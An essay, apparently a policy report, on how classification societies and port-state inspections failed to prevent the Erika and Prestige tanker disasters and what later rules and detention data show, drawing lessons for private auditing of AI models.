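|---|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | Bureau Veritas, the ship's society at the time | The two tanks in unacceptable condition, with steel up to 19% thinner | It required new steel in the worst places |
| December 1997 | Port officials in Rotterdam | Several faults, including a corroded wall in the crew's quarters | They held the ship for 24 hours |
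| February 1998 | RINA, before accepting the ship | The tanks in extremely bad condition, and parts of the deck up to 68% thinner | It refused to class the ship without major repairs |
| May 1998 | Port officials in Norway | Eleven faults, including hull corrosion | Norway asked other ports to give the ship priority |
| June to August 1998 | RINA, during repairs in Montenegro | Deck steel about 15% thinner on average and up to 26% in places | It gave the ship its highest class |
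| May 1999 | Port officials in Sardinia | No faults, after checking only the certificates | The ship lost its priority for inspection |
| November 1999 | RINA | Thinner steel in the same two tanks, which it didn't measure | It asked for measurements before January |

The ship sank 18 days after the last of these surveys. A contractor had apparently come to the ship in Cartagena to measure its steel, but put the job off because it lacked some equipment. Nobody came to do it at the next two ports.

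The owner paid the societies' surveyors, who went into the tanks and found the corrosion but let the ship keep sailing. Port officials had no such reason to please the owner, but they never examined the inside of the hull. Ships in port are usually loading or unloading, which makes the tanks hard to enter.

Oil companies' inspectors had the same difficulty. They visited the Erika seven times in its last year and mostly repeated what its captains said about the tanks. Many companies share these reports through a database, so one captain's remark could look like the findings of several inspectors. The companies still reached different decisions. Texaco approved the ship on 20 November 1999, and three days later BP refused to approve it until the owner fixed a list of faults. Total hired it four times that year.

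Malta had little independent evidence. A service company carried out the flag state's own survey in May 1999, and the owners paid for that as well. The commission concluded that such surveys seemed little more than an occasional check on whether the society's surveyors were competent.

### The Prestige

Three years later the Prestige, a 26-year-old Bahamas-flagged tanker, was passing Spain on its way from Latvia to Gibraltar with 76,972 tonnes of fuel oil. On 13 November 2002 a large wave broke open its side. The Spanish authorities refused the captain's request for shelter and ordered the ship out to sea, where it broke in two and sank six days later. Oil washed up in Spain and France.

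ABS had classed the Prestige for its whole working life. It found corrosion in the No. 3 side tanks at the special survey in China in spring 2001, according to Professional Mariner's *In the aftermath of Prestige*. The owner made repairs, and ABS's Houston headquarters then renewed the certificate a day after receiving summaries of the survey, without waiting for the full report on the steel's thickness. At the annual survey in May 2002, the surveyor didn't inspect the tank where the hull later began to fail.

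ABS had good reason to think such tanks needed closer attention. After the Erika sank, it proposed that societies inspect all ballast tanks every year on ships over 15 years old. The other societies accepted only a weaker version, and ABS chose not to adopt its full proposal alone, perhaps because a stricter society can lose customers to its rivals. The proposal wouldn't have covered the starboard No. 3 tank anyway, because that tank could carry either oil or ballast. In October 2001, after a failure on another tanker, ABS concluded that these dual-purpose tanks on older tankers also needed annual inspection, but it hadn't changed its rules by the following May.

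Even a better survey might not have saved the Prestige. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Report of the investigation into the loss of the Bahamian registered tanker* (2004) suggests that the tank had probably been weakened by some combination of corrosion, metal fatigue, stress where new steel joined old, and damage from other vessels. Any damage from other vessels would have occurred in St Petersburg, where the ship spent 131 days as a floating store after its last survey.

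After the accident, the Bahamian minister responsible said the ship had been "in sound condition", BahamasB2B reported. She based this on ABS's completed surveys, so the flag state was vouching for the ship with evidence from a society that the shipowner had paid.

### What the courts decided

French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution, along with Total, the Erika owner's representative and the head of its management company. The IOPC Funds, which compensate victims of oil spills, report that the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, upheld most of the appeal court's rulings in September 2012. RINA also had to pay damages. Court-appointed experts had concluded that RINA should have detected the corrosion in its 1999 surveys, according to the insurer ITIC.

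The Erika sank outside French territorial waters but inside France's exclusive economic zone. UNEP's summary says the Court of Cassation held that French courts could judge the case. Institut Français de la Mer's *Arrêt Erika* (2012) criticised the ruling as a very French reading of international law and noted that the court had rejected its own Advocate General's advice, which is rare. Malta was not among those convicted, although RINA had issued the ship's legal certificates in Malta's name.

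Spain sued ABS in New York for more than $1 billion (Swain 2010, *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al*). It argued that coastal states depend on the societies because those states can't inspect every passing ship. Judge Swain ruled that ABS owed Spain no legal duty in these circumstances. Spain had conceded that ordinary carelessness wouldn't be enough, and the appeal court also found for ABS, but on the narrower ground that Spain hadn't produced enough evidence of recklessness. As Livingston explains, this left open whether a society could ever owe a coastal state such a duty. No Spanish ruling on ABS's liability seems to have followed.

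The French state had more success against ABS. An appeal court in Bordeaux refused the society immunity for its classification work, and ABS failed to get that decision overturned, according to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2020, in a case about a Panamanian-flagged ferry that sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. RINA, which had certified the ferry, claimed immunity because it had acted for Panama. Agence Europe's *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel* reports that the court let survivors and families sue in Italy.

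ABS said in its 2004 review that it was ready to be held accountable, but in proportion to its fees. One claim like Spain's could ruin a society, but a society that risks nothing has less reason to be strict. Liability for AI auditors poses the same dilemma. Liability law still differs between countries, so a coastal state's chances of compensation depend a good deal on where it can sue.

### New rules for societies and flag states

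The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, now has a code for "recognised organisations", the societies that flag states authorise. IMO members must write the code into their own law. Britain does this through formal agreements with each society, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency.

European Union members, including Malta, may delegate surveys only to societies that the European Commission has recognised, while Panama and Liberia can choose from more societies. The Commission can fine a recognised society or withdraw its recognition.

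The IMO also audits flag states. European port authorities treat a ship as low risk only if its flag state has had such an audit and has a good inspection record. This gives flag states a reason to accept an audit, but the published criterion requires evidence that the audit took place and doesn't mention its result.

### Inspections by port states

A port state can inspect foreign ships that call at its harbours and detain unsafe ones. Twenty-seven countries currently share this work under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). In 2025 they detained ships after 688 inspections and banned 19 ships from their ports. Anyone can look up a ship's inspection results.

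The Paris MoU also publishes white, grey and black lists of flag states, based on three years of inspections. Paris MoU (2026) says the current lists took effect on 1 July 2026. They use an allowed detention rate, *p*, of 7%. A flag with *N* inspections joins the white list if its detentions fall below

Np − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p)).

The last part of the formula allows for chance. The Bahamas had 1,604 inspections, so 7% would be about 112 detentions, and the formula lowers the limit to 95. It had 40. Panama had 338 detentions against a limit of 369, so it is also on the white list, although ports detained its ships more often than average. Being on the white list therefore means that a fleet's detention rate is clearly below 7%, which is a fairly generous standard when the overall rate is about 4%.

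A similar table rates the societies. It counts only detentions for faults that port officials hold the society responsible for.

| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions linked to the society | Share | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 700 | 8 | 1.1% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |
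| Hellas Naval Bureau | 106 | 6 | 5.7% | Low |

A flag state or a cargo owner can use this table to avoid the worst societies. It is less useful for comparing the good ones, because careful shipowners, whose ships would rarely be detained anyway, may prefer certain societies. Port officials also find some faults more easily than others. Faulty fire doors and similar openings made up 3.1% of all the faults they recorded in 2025, but they could miss a thinning ballast tank like the Erika's.

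### Whether the paid inspectors have improved

Detention figures don't establish whether private societies inspect ships reliably. The share of European and Canadian port inspections that ended in a detention rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025, and the Paris MoU, which coordinates those inspections, found no single cause. It also reports "a measurable decline in the quality" of certain societies, although this hasn't yet changed their ratings. Stricter port officials could account for part of the increase, but that wouldn't show that ships had become safer.

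Results look better in the Asia-Pacific. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* says that accidents there have declined and that the trend correlates strongly with the detention rate. The region's port authorities take this as proof that their inspections work. They may be right, but newer ships could also have reduced both accidents and detentions. Neither report compares the societies' work before and after the reforms, so it is unclear whether the new rules made their surveyors more reliable.

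### Private inspectors for AI

A state without AI specialists could authorise private auditors, much as the Marshall Islands can authorise ship surveyors. It would gain expertise it couldn't otherwise afford, and developers would pay for the audits. But the auditors would have a conflict of interest, as the societies do. The state would also need a few experts of its own, or it could end up repeating an auditor's assurances, as the Bahamian minister did.

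The most important check in shipping came from parties the shipowner didn't pay. Port officials detained the tanker Erika twice, and their successors now publish figures that outsiders can use to judge the societies. But independence wasn't enough when inspectors from outside the societies couldn't get into the tanks. An independent AI evaluator who can use only the public version of a model has much the same problem with access.

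Governments could publish a similar performance list for AI auditors, showing how often a model had a serious fault that its auditor should have caught, but there would be too few audits. The Paris MoU rates a society only after 60 inspections in three years. If ten developers each had the yearly audit that Illinois will require, all their auditors together would complete only 30 audits in that time. A list of individual failures, with an explanation of each, would be more useful than a percentage.

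Ports can also detain a ship, which gives its owner a strong reason to repair it because a detained ship earns nothing. Most states lack this power over AI. Ghana, for example, can seldom shut down a model that runs on a company's computers abroad. Such a model is most like a ship that passes a country without calling at its ports. The Paris MoU warns that these ships escape its regular inspections, and the Prestige was one of them when it passed Spain.
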